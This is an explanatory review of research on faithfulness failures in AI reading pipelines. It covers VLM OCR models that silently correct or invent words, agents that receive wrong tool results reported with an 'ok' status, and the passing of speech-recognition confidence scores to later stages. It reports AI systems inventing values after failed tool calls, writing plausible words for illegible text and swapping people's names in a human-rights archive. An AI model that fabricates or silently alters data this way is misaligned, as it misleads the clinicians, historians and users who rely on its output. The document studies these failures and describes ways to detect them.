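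In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on scrambled Ancient Greek and Arabic text. They scrambled the word order in one series, leaving each word intact, and the characters in the other. The table gives the change in character error rate (CER), in points, between normal text and the most heavily scrambled version. Each system's figure is the median over its pages or paragraphs.

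| Scrambled | Language | VLMs | Traditional programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Greek | +0.17 to +0.62 | −0.01 to +0.05 |
| Word order | Arabic | 0.00 to +1.65 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Characters | Greek | +12.61 to +42.45 | +2.79 to +6.05 |
| Characters | Arabic | +10.55 to +26.24 | +2.53 to +5.65 |

When characters were scrambled, even the least affected VLM lost more accuracy than the most affected traditional program did on text in the same language. Strange word order made little difference, so the VLMs seem to depend much more on familiar words than on familiar sentences.

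Not all of these increases reflect repairs, however. The heaviest scrambling redistributes a sentence's letters at random among its words, which leaves no recognisable word to restore. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that the VLMs may be worse at reading unfamiliar strings of letters.

Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read single highlighted words that they had altered. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when they had scrambled the letters and in 6.0% when they had swapped in similar-looking letters, but never when they had replaced the word with random letters. It made this error most often on short words, restoring 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

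When olmOCR, a VLM trained for documents, misread scrambled English words on whole pages, it wrote the original word 58.6% of the time. The figure was zero for Tesseract and another traditional program, and also for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, whose WER rose by at most 0.23 points under any kind of alteration in English. A strong language model can therefore copy altered text about as well as a program without a language model.

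Document-reading models can be more likely to correct a word with one changed letter than a scrambled word. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced CHAOS-Bench, which changes one character in two or three words on each page of an academic paper and counts how many of those words a model copies as printed. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on this test and found that they copied between 3.0% and 17.9% of the altered words. MinerU2.5-Pro copied 6.3%. But when Lee and colleagues scrambled 7% of the words on English pages, the same model's WER rose by only 0.61 points, so it must have copied roughly nine in ten of the scrambled words.

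The two tests use different pages and scoring, which may explain part of the contrast. Another likely reason is that one wrong letter leaves the intended word obvious. Measurements inside Qwen3-VL-4B support this second explanation, because the model rarely restored scrambled words unless the scrambling had hardly changed its internal representation of them. A test that uses only heavily garbled words could therefore pass a model that corrects nearly every small misspelling.

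Lower image quality also appears to make models rely more on context. When Liu and colleagues reduced image resolution from 1288 to 448, the gap in PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's accuracy between normal and scrambled text grew from 3.6 to 31.0 points, as Bayes' rule predicts for a weaker signal. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) found that another model, DeepSeek-OCR, fell to 19.84% precision on random letters in the smallest of several modes tested. Liu and colleagues caution that the gap is only an approximate measure of reliance on context, because scrambled text is unlike anything in training. Still, a team that shrinks its scans to save money should run the test on the shrunken scans.

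### Misread letters and likely words

A VLM can write a wrong word because it misread the letters, or because the word was likely whatever the letters were. To tell these apart, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the image gain of each token, or word fragment, in a transcript:

gain = log P(token | image, prompt, text so far) − log P(token | prompt, text so far)

The model was run over its own transcript twice, once with the page image and once without, to measure how much the image raised the log probability of each token. If a token has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.4 without it, this gain is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page.

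When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a Greek word with a quite different one, the median gain was 0.17, meaning the wrong word was only about 1.2 times as probable with the image as without it. This is what one would expect of a guess from context. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median gain was 1.97, a factor of about seven, so something on the page had made the wrong word more likely, although the two kinds of error look alike in a transcript.

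The comparison with smaller errors was just as mixed. In olmOCR, whole-word replacements had a lower gain than wrong accents on the right letters. In Qwen3-VL-8B they had a higher gain, and in the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B there was no clear difference. In Arabic, whole-word replacements had the lower median gain in all three models. The paper therefore warns against attributing all such errors to the language prior.

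Attempts to fix the problem have similarly inconsistent results. The M3ID method favours tokens that the image makes more probable, which should help if models rely too little on the page. It lowered the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.06 and 1.73 points in Greek, but raised it by 7.76 and 2.91 points in Arabic.

Image gain also doesn't work as a simple test for wrong words. Correct Greek tokens from Qwen3-VL-8B had a median gain of 0.45, lower than that of its wrong words, because the model needs little information from the image to produce a predictable word. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, and it worked for only three of the five VLMs.

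### Low error rates and altered names

On real scans, average accuracy did not distinguish vision-language models (VLMs) from conventional OCR engines. In Greek, the VLM LightOnOCR-1B and a version of Kraken trained on similar books both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. The words they got wrong differed more. In Arabic, 44.5% of the VLMs' misread words came out as other real words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract, so a spelling checker would catch a smaller share of the VLMs' errors.

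The consequences are clearest in an archive where individual names matter. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested OCR programs and VLMs on 175 microfilmed pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The pages come from an archive that historians and human rights investigators use.

The VLM Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had the lowest median CER at 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional program. But on a few pages Qwen omitted long passages or kept repeating the same text, which raised its mean CER to 11.17%, slightly above docTR's 10.23%.

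Failures that large are easy to find, but the researchers also found less obvious ones by comparing transcripts with the images. Some VLMs replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the print was legible. Some added names to lists of people, again where the text was clear. Such errors barely affect the CER. On a page of 2,000 characters, a wrong five-letter surname adds at most 0.25 percentage points.

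The prompt told the models to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and write "[ilegible]" for text they could not read. When shown a patch with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs still wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model. They also preserved spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) but left "permamentes" unchanged. The verbatim prompt that worked well for Gemini on clean print may therefore not work as well for other models on poor scans.

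Gardella and colleagues present examples but don't count them, so readers can't estimate from the study how many names per hundred pages a VLM would change. The examples do show that even the model with the lowest median error rate can give a historian the wrong person's name.

### Training models to leave gaps and keep oddities

Developers can also train a VLM to leave out what it can't read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a benchmark called KIE-HVQA with 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. They blurred or covered parts of the answers and sorted the characters into three classes:

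- clear characters, which the model has to copy
- characters that are partly hidden but that a person could still recognise, which it has to copy and also report as doubtful
- unreadable characters, which it has to leave blank

In one example, part of the word "Beautiful" is hidden. The "e" is still recognisable, but the "t" and the first "i" after it are not, so the right output is "Beau", a gap and "ful". The training reward scores the model's lists of doubtful and clear characters and its final answer:

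reward = c₁ × doubtful + c₂ × clear + c₃ × final

Each score is 1 − d/n, where d is the edit distance from the correct text and n is the length of the longer text. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each score counts. If the model fills the gap with "Beautiful", its final answer is two edits away from the correct text, and the score for that answer falls from 1 to 0.78. The model loses reward even though it guessed the right word, because the image did not support the guess.

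The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on worked examples and then with this reward. Its average score was 52.20 out of 100 after the worked examples and 58.05 after both stages, compared with 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.21 for GPT-4o. Some of its lead may come from practice with the unusual answer format, which the other models did not have, and all of these models are now old. Comparing versions of the trained model gives stronger evidence that the reward helped. The version rewarded only for clear characters scored 44.15 on unclear ones, while the version trained with all three parts of the reward scored 61.34. Scores on ordinary OCR questions hardly changed.

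A model that leaves gaps for hidden characters may still correct a misspelling it can see clearly. Lee and colleagues point out that the evidence is missing in the first case, whereas the model overrides it in the second. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce visible errors instead of correcting them. Two-fifths of their training pages contained altered text, and the reward for these pages included the share of altered words that the model reproduced exactly.

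On CHAOS-Bench, the share of altered words that Qwen3.5-2B kept rose from 4.0% to 59.9%, though it still lost about two in five. Its score on a general test of document reading also rose, from 80.1 to 91.2, so it became more literal without getting worse at reading documents overall.

### Testing a document reader before use

A team can find out how its own document reader behaves with a small set of pages and some patience.

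1. Take documents like the ones the pipeline will handle and edit their source text. Change one letter in ordinary words, including short ones. Put in rare names that are close to common ones, as "Michaella" is to "Michaela", and numbers that are valid but unusual. Keep a list of every alteration.
2. Add some lines with scrambled letters, and the same lines unscrambled. The difference in error rate gives a rough idea of how much the reader depends on familiar words.
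3. Turn the pages into images of the quality the pipeline will receive. If the real documents are scans, print the test pages and scan them. Then cover a few words completely, to see whether the reader leaves a gap or fills it.
4. Run the reader at least five times with the prompt it will have in use. Run it on unaltered pages too, because a verbatim prompt can make those worse.
5. Score each altered word separately as copied, restored to its usual form, or wrong in some other way.

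If the reader copies 300 altered words without changing any, the team can be about 95% confident that it changes fewer than 1% of such words. Repeated runs on the same 300 words don't count as new words, since a reader like Marker makes the same changes every time. They do help find occasional errors, but five runs can miss one. An error that occurs in one run in five on average, as the wrong highway number may have, has a 33% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

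Planted errors can't cover everything, so the team should also check a sample of real pages. A traditional OCR program can read the same pages, and a person can then check the image wherever its output differs from the model's. This works well on clean print. On poor scans, the OCR program makes so many errors that it may be better to check only names, numbers and negations, and to have a person read a few complete pages.

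A checker has to settle every disagreement by looking at the image, even if the PDF has a text layer. In the inquiry report, one who trusted the text layer would have marked "COVID-19" as Gemini's mistake and changed it to "COvID-19".

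## Wrong tool results that arrive without an error message

A silent tool error is a reply from a software tool that is well formed but wrong and carries no error message. A language model that looks something up with a tool often has only the tool's reply, whereas anyone who doubts a transcript can check it against the original page or recording.

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. Suppose an agent has to check a dose that depends on body weight. It writes a call such as get_weight("P-204"). A program called the harness runs the call and adds the reply, perhaps {"status": "ok", "weight_kg": 70}, to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another call or writes its answer.

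When a tool returns the status "ok", it means only that the call ran. If the tool returns a person's weight that is three years old, or one that a fault has changed from 70 to 35, the reply has the same fields and the same "ok" as a correct reply. A list that stops after its first hundred entries is still a valid list, so an agent may treat it as complete.

Real services often return wrong results without an error message. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The correct query returned 28,417 people. A query with "vice_president" instead of the expected "vp" returned none. When the range was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service dropped the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no size limit. All three replies carried the standard HTTP success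 code. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research services, with some counts up to 691 times too large.

### Accepting, explaining away and replacing

An agent that receives a weight of 35 kg for an adult who weighs 70 kg can respond in three ways. It can accept the value and calculate half the correct dose. It can find the value odd but explain it away, for instance by assuming that the patient is severely underweight. Or it can silently repair the value by replacing it with its own guess, such as 70 kg because many adults weigh about that. The guess happens to be right here, but the same repair would introduce an error if the patient really weighed 35 kg.

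The most common response seems to be to accept the wrong result. In *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), four small models answered factual questions from memory and then again after seeing a tool's reply. When the remembered answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. Models used for text correction often make the opposite mistake and change correct words, but they are instructed to make changes, whereas an agent's tool is there to supply the answer.

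In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested the opposite case, in which a model should use the tool's value even though it contradicts what the model has probably memorised. Of the 19 models, 17 each called the tool and then ignored its value in 0.7–5.5% of tasks, compared with 11.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures include any answer that fails to use the returned value, so not all of these answers were guesses from memory.

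Guessing is a bigger risk when the reply contains nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. With a typical working prompt, 14.1% of responses either asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

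- error status: 0.0%
- "ok" with the value cut off: 3.5%
- "ok" with a stale or expired record: 18.6%
- "ok" with garbled characters: 23.3%
- "ok" with the value redacted: 45.3%

These figures are an upper limit on how often models guess, because they also count answers that repeat the unusable content, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly mixes the two. It reports confident fabrication in 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool, but attributes it to agents accepting bad data when they first encounter it.

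*SilentProbe* gives a more direct count. The agent invented a figure in 12% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty search result. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, though its search had found none. In 41% of the runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed. It tried another search term in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts worked.

Explaining away is harder to count because it depends on how one reads the agent's words. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tried to code it separately from plain acknowledgement, but the language model doing the coding agreed too little with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.47). The study's conclusions therefore rest on the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

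### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan's study, from October 2026, used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems such as trading, travel booking and file management. It tested six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and one ordinary model. Each model did every task twice under each of five conditions, and one pair repeated all of its trials with an extra line in the prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials.

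Four of the conditions injected a single fault. Three were loud, meaning the agent received an error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth was quiet, meaning the call succeeded but the harness altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20–60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Later calls worked normally, except that the agent had to work around a missing tool.

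| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Reached the usual end state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three faults that produced an error message. The rates were nearly identical for all three, even though the faults call for different remedies, so agents seem to react to the error message itself.

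The 58.8% for altered values must include some complaints that agents would have made anyway, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong (first row). If such complaints are equally likely whether or not the value is wrong, agents really noticed (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the altered values. The same correction lowers the figure for loud faults only to 88%. Without this correction, a model that complained about everything would get a perfect score.

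Reasoning models reported problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points across all four faults, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Kraishan suggests that longer deliberation helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps it check a value. The scoring could also explain the pattern, because any next call that differs from the faulty one counts as a change of plan. An agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to the next step therefore counts as having changed its plan, while one that sensibly repeats a call after a timeout does not. Detection is scored from what the agent wrote, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it counts as having missed it. The drop in detection was clearest for Qwen (84.0% to 67.5%) and could be due to chance for DeepSeek. Recovery did not differ reliably in any family.

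The extra prompt line was an instruction to the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of altered values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. An agent that asks for a share price usually doesn't know precisely what price to expect, and the instruction doesn't provide that information.

"Usual end state" in the table means that the simulated system ended up exactly as it did in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for the other figures. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate. The 60.4% for altered values is not reassuring, because the harness changed what the agent read but not the underlying system. An agent could therefore leave every record correct and still report a wrong number to the user.

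### When a warning helps

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of testing models with a tool that fails silently. The researchers gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator that replaced a digit, changed the size of the number or flipped its sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it, and their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

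A two-sentence warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped a good deal. When the models reasoned step by step, it raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4.

Kraishan argues that the results differ because the calculator models judged a single output, while the agents had to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. Another difference, probably at least as important, is that a model can redo the sum from the information in the problem but can't work out a patient's weight or a share price that way. In *Tools Fail*, models were better at rejecting wrong results for problems they could solve themselves. The warning also said that the tool might be wrong, while a general request to check results does not.

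*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a warning can work in longer tasks too. Nine models attempted the 400 tasks in its benchmark, ToolMaze, with explicit errors and with implicit ones, such as a negative stock count. Some faults affected only the first call and others were permanent. A longer prompt warned that tools might fail and described ways to recover. With first-call implicit faults, this prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7's went from 9.50% to 9.25%. A negative stock count is visibly impossible, so a warned model can spot it. Repeating the call after a first-call fault also gets the right value, whether or not the model understood what was wrong.

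Even with the warning, agents recovered from 81% of first-call explicit errors but only about 28% of implicit ones. When the faults were permanent, they recovered from 38% of explicit errors and about 18% of implicit ones. Among the open-weight models, recovery rose by only 4.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, while success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.9 points.

### Range checks and invariants

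Prompts work for some models and faults but not others, so it is safer to check the value in the harness, before the model reads it. The simplest option is a type check. For example, a rule that a balance must be a number rejects "#Zx!!", an empty field and "[REDACTED]".

A range check also requires the number to be plausible, and how well it works depends on the quantity. The 20–60% shifts from Kraishan's experiment would turn a true body temperature of 37.0 °C into 44.4–59.2 °C or 14.8–29.6 °C, and a permitted range of 34–42 °C catches all of these values. The same shifts would turn a true weight of 70 kg into 84–112 kg or 28–56 kg. A permitted range of 30–250 kg for adults catches only the values below 30 kg, so it misses the 35 kg in the dosing example.

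A range check catches every shift of 20% or more only if the top of the range is less than 1.2 times the bottom. Otherwise a value near the bottom can rise by 20% and still pass. The ratio is 1.24 for temperature, which nearly meets the condition, and 8.3 for weight. No sensible weight range for adults would come close to 1.2.

The patient's own history allows a tighter range. If the last recorded weight was 71 kg, a rule that flags changes of more than 10% catches every shifted value above. The rule would miss a stale weight, because an old value matches the history, so catching one requires the date of the measurement.

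An invariant is a relation that must hold between correct results. Dip and colleagues use one for counts:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, 30 of them blood. A correct service returns 30 for human blood samples and 90 for human samples other than blood, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the blood filter in the first query, it returns 120, and the sum is 210. If it ignores the filter in both, the sum is 240. Both sums differ from the total of 120, so the harness can detect the error without having the correct blood count.

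What the harness does after the check matters as much as the check itself. Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. When the harness passed on the count with a warning, the rate was still 70.1%. Also allowing the models to answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the harness withheld the count and accepted only checked counts, the rate fell to 1.7%. Newer models were no safer without the check. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs. A warning cut that to 11.3% but made the model worse on fault-free tasks. Withholding the count cut it to zero.

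Withholding mostly leaves users with no number. The seven models answered correctly in only 2.4% of faulty runs, down from 16.4%, though their accuracy on fault-free tasks did not change. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method, the harness still released wrong counts in 24.5% of cases.

In another test, the harness tried to repair a failed count by working it out another way. On the same six kinds of fault, this produced more correct counts than withholding (79 against 41 out of 216) but also more wrong ones (102 against 53). The harness marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. This is also silent repair, though by an ordinary program rather than a language model, and the "verified" label discourages people from checking the result.

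### Second sources and reviewers

Checking a second source can catch a wrong value that seems plausible and passes every rule. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool returns a believable sales amount paired with the wrong store, while the source table still has the correct pairing. Looking up the store in the table would reveal the error.

Calling the same tool again is a poor substitute. In tests by Dip and colleagues, sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault was permanent. When the fault cleared after one call, this worked better than their own method, with 60.4% task success on ToolMaze against 47.6%. But it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, so a harness should retry only calls that read data. Two different tools may not be independent. If both copy their weights from the same database, they will return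 the same stale value.

Another option is a separate reviewer, usually a second language model that reads the tool's reply before the agent acts on it. IBM Research's open-source *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) includes one called Silent Error Review. It reads the user's question, the reply and, optionally, the tool's specification, then rates the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. It is meant for replies such as "Service under maintenance" that arrive with a success code. On a benchmark of database questions, adding this reviewer nearly doubled the average share that the agent fully or partly accomplished, and the agent needed fewer steps.

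That gain may not carry over to plausible wrong numbers, because a reviewer that sees only the reply has no more evidence than the agent. Dip and colleagues tested this with a different reviewer, which could block results. When it saw only the agent's calls and replies, 70.8% of answers in faulty runs were still wrong. The figure fell to 6.1% when the reviewer also saw the results of the extra count queries. A team that adds a reviewer should therefore give it something to compare the value with, such as the patient's earlier weights.

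### Status fields

The simplest remedy is for the tool to report when a record is old or a list is incomplete. Many tools can detect this but return "ok" regardless. A more useful reply would be `{"status": "stale", "weight_kg": 70, "measured": "2023-11-02"}`, or, for an incomplete list, the status "partial" with the number of entries returned and the total. The harness can then reject a stale weight for a dose calculation and fetch the remaining entries of a partial list.

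The best evidence for this is that Sethi and colleagues found 0.0% dishonest responses after an "error" status and up to 45.3% after an "ok". They didn't test "stale" or "partial", so a team would have to check that its model also acts on those statuses, or have the harness enforce them.

A model can also fill in a status field itself. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and to choose FAILED if the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. They fell only to 6.54% when the instruction told the model to verify the result but gave it no way to report failure. Every tool call in the test had failed, so the result does not show how often a model would write FAILED after a good reply. The status line also would not help with the 35 kg, which looks like a usable value.

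Tool owners can prevent some wrong results by rejecting requests that contain unrecognized parameter names or values. In *SilentProbe*, models chose an unlisted search term in all 88 attempts when the tool's description gave only one example of an accepted value. After the researchers added the full list of accepted values to the tool's machine-readable definition, silent failures fell to 0 of 89. Dip and colleagues got a similar benefit on nine real services by checking parameter names against the published list. When the documentation was slightly wrong, this check reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because an agent that gets an error message can correct its request and try again.

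## Passing confidence and alternatives to the next stage

A tool can report that a record is stale, and a speech recogniser can report which words are doubtful and what else the speaker may have said. A pipeline that passes on only the single best output discards this information.

### What a recogniser can hand over

Suppose a doctor says "give fifteen milligrams at night". The recogniser hesitates between "fifteen" and "fifty", and between "at night" and "tonight". It gives the four possible sentences these probabilities:

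- give fifteen milligrams at night: 0.48
- give fifty milligrams at night: 0.22
- give fifty milligrams tonight: 0.18
- give fifteen milligrams tonight: 0.12

The next stage can receive this result in several forms.

| Form | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|
| One-best output | give fifteen milligrams at night |
| Word scores | give (1.00) fifteen (0.60) milligrams (1.00) at (0.70) night (0.70) |
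| Ranked list, or n-best list | the sentences above, best first, cut off after n of them |
| Lattice | a graph in which "fifteen" (0.60) leads on to "at night" (0.80) or "tonight" (0.20), and "fifty" (0.40) leads on to "at night" (0.55) or "tonight" (0.45) |
| Word confusion network | give; fifteen (0.60) or fifty (0.40); milligrams; at (0.70) or no word (0.30); night (0.70) or tonight (0.30) |

The lattice is the fullest form, and all the others can be derived from it. Each path through the graph is a candidate sentence. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a path's total cost is the sum of the costs along it, which penalize poor fit to the audio and unlikely wording. The lowest-cost path is the one-best output, and the n lowest-cost paths make up the n-best list.

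Each simpler form loses information. Word scores show that "fifteen" is doubtful but not that the other candidate is "fifty". A list of two sentences leaves out "tonight", although that word's total probability is 0.30. The Frisian recogniser used by Hao and colleagues kept up to 50 partial transcripts while it worked, but the language model received only the best five results.

A confusion network keeps every word but does not record which words occurred together. In the lattice, "fifty milligrams tonight" (0.18) is more likely than "fifteen milligrams tonight" (0.12). Multiplying the network's score for each dose by its score for "tonight" reverses the order, giving 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 for "fifty" and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for "fifteen".

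Many builders can't choose among these forms because the full n-best output is often inaccessible, as *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) points out. They can instead run several recognisers and pool the transcripts. *Game-Oriented ASR Error Correction via RAG-Enhanced LLM* (2025) does this and shuffles the transcripts so that the language model doesn't learn to favour one recogniser.

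### What a language model gains from the alternatives

Most language models read text, so a word confusion network must first be converted to a string. In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote the alternatives for each word side by side, separated by bars. The question "how many total yards did Denver gain" became "how many towel|two|total|tow|tall yards did denver game|gain". They then dropped every alternative with a probability below 0.3, which left "game|gain" as the only place with more than one option.

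In this format, the doctor's order would read "give fifteen|fifty milligrams at night|tonight". The format drops the scores and the possibility that "at" is absent, so the string also permits "at tonight". The cut-off causes a more serious loss. If a word scores above 0.7, its alternatives share less than 0.3, and the cut-off removes them all. If the recogniser had given "fifteen" 0.75 and "fifty" 0.25, the language model would have received no sign of doubt about the dose.

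Everson and colleagues tested the format on 4,800 spoken questions, each about a paragraph that the language model received as correct text. They showed GPT-3.5 one worked example, then counted how often its answer matched the expected one exactly:

- one-best output: 43.0%
- alternatives, with the cut-off: 44.7%
- the most accurate candidate in the n-best list: 45.1%
- true question: 47.9%

The alternatives recovered most of what a perfect choice from the list would have gained, but that was only about two points. Without the worked example, they lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 35.3% when the prompt explained the bar, and to 27.3% when it did not. A smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, did worse with the alternatives whether or not it had an example.

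Including alternative words helped with some questions but hurt with others. The recogniser turned "when was his article published" into "one was his article published", and GPT-3.5 answered with the article's title. Given "one|when", it found the year. But for a question about what certain teachers do not do, which the recogniser had transcribed perfectly, the network had "knocked|knock" in place of "not", and the model answered "knock". When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the one-best output worked better, because most of the alternatives were wrong too.

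GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model may well read such notation without an example. Training on the format is another option. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023), researchers at Apple trained a language model on n-best lists for two tasks, spotting keywords and deciding whether someone was talking to a device. The model did better on both tasks with n-best lists than with one-best output. *Device-Directed Speech Detection* adds each candidate's cost in brackets at the end of its line. Unlike a confidence score, a cost is lower for likelier candidates, so a prompt that includes such numbers should explain whether lower or higher means likelier.

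### Correcting only where the score is low

A pipeline can also use the scores without showing them to the language model, by sending it only the doubtful text. Naderi and colleagues tried this on English audiobooks with three sizes of Whisper. In one version, a sentence went to the language model only if at least one word scored below 0.7. The table gives WER in percent on the easier recordings.

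| Recogniser | Uncorrected | Corrected by GPT-3.5 | Corrected by GPT-4 | Sentences sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 8.13 | 6.55 | 5.65 | 86.6% |
| Whisper Medium | 4.27 | 3.42 | 3.54 | 64.3% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 2.78 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 53.0% |

Correction improved the output of the two weaker recognisers but made the strongest one's output slightly worse. The filter protected less text than one might expect, since it still sent more than half of the strongest recogniser's sentences to the corrector.

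A stricter version listed the words that scored below a threshold and instructed GPT-3.5 to change only those. On a development set, this reduced Whisper Tiny's WER from 8.51% to 7.55% at best, whereas correcting every sentence freely reduced it to 6.65%. The restriction probably blocks many good repairs, because a recognition error often spans several words, some of which may have high scores. It might still suit a hospital, where preventing harmful changes matters more than lowering the average error rate.

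*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* puts the scores in the prompt instead. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 130,000 pairs of faulty and correct transcripts from people with Parkinson's disease. A typical input was "how (1.00) many (0.85) rafelles (0.61)", and the right output was "how many refills". The researchers calculated the scores from entropy, which measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

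score = 1 − entropy / maximum entropy

The score is 1 if all the probability is on one output and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Because recognisers are often overconfident, the researchers also used a variant of this formula with an adjustable setting. They compared the corrector that used the scores with one trained on the same transcripts without them, and with a filter that sent a sentence to the corrector without scores only if a word scored below a threshold. The table gives WER in percent.

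| Recordings | Uncorrected | Corrector without scores | Word filter | Scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, shared material | 15.64 | 4.69 | 4.55 | 4.95 |
| Parkinson's, other speech | 9.94 | 10.56 | 9.87 | 9.48 |
| TORGO, other speech disorders | 10.83 | 20.01 | 10.73 | 10.58 |

All three methods did well on the shared material, but it consists of texts that many participants read aloud, so the correctors had probably seen the same sentences in training. The other two rows are a better guide to new speech. There, the corrector without scores increased errors, nearly doubling them on TORGO. Adding scores prevented that increase but improved on no correction by less than half a point. A simple word filter also prevented much of the increase. Both methods are shown at the best of several settings, which overstates their performance equally.

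In one TORGO-style overcorrection, the speaker said "cub bear teased his papa". The recogniser transcribed this correctly and gave "teased" a confidence score of 0.99, but the corrector without scores changed it to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times. The corrector that received the score kept "teased".

On the shared material, the corrector with scores improved 63.8% of the low-confidence utterances and 17.5% of the high-confidence ones. Low-confidence utterances contain more errors, so any corrector would improve more of them, which makes this contrast weaker evidence than it looks. The rates of harm are more informative. Of the low-confidence utterances in the other Parkinson's speech, the model changed 53.3% and made 12.0% worse, so between a fifth and a quarter of its changes did harm. Of the high-confidence utterances, it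 changed 18.5% and made 5.0% worse, so just over a quarter of its changes did harm. The model did less damage to high-confidence transcripts because it changed fewer of them, but its changes were no safer.

### How scores mislead

A speech recogniser can give a wrong word a higher confidence score than the correct words around it. In another example from the same study, someone said "what apple trading at" and the recogniser wrote "trained" for "trading". It scored "trained" at 0.96, above the correct words "apple" (0.93) and "at" (0.94). The corrector that received the scores still fixed the error. A rule that allowed changes only to words scored below 0.95 would have blocked that correction while allowing changes to "apple" and "at".

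An average confidence score can hide a doubtful field. If the dose in a 30-word dictated order scores 0.30 and every other word scores 0.99, the average is 0.967. Averaging over a whole page would hide the low score even more. Naderi and colleagues also tested a filter that sent a sentence for correction if its average was below 0.95, and this order would have passed it unchecked. A filter based on the lowest-scoring word would catch it. In their tests, the two filters gave similar results, but on the shared Parkinson's material the word filter reached a WER of 4.55%, compared with 8.08% for a sentence filter.

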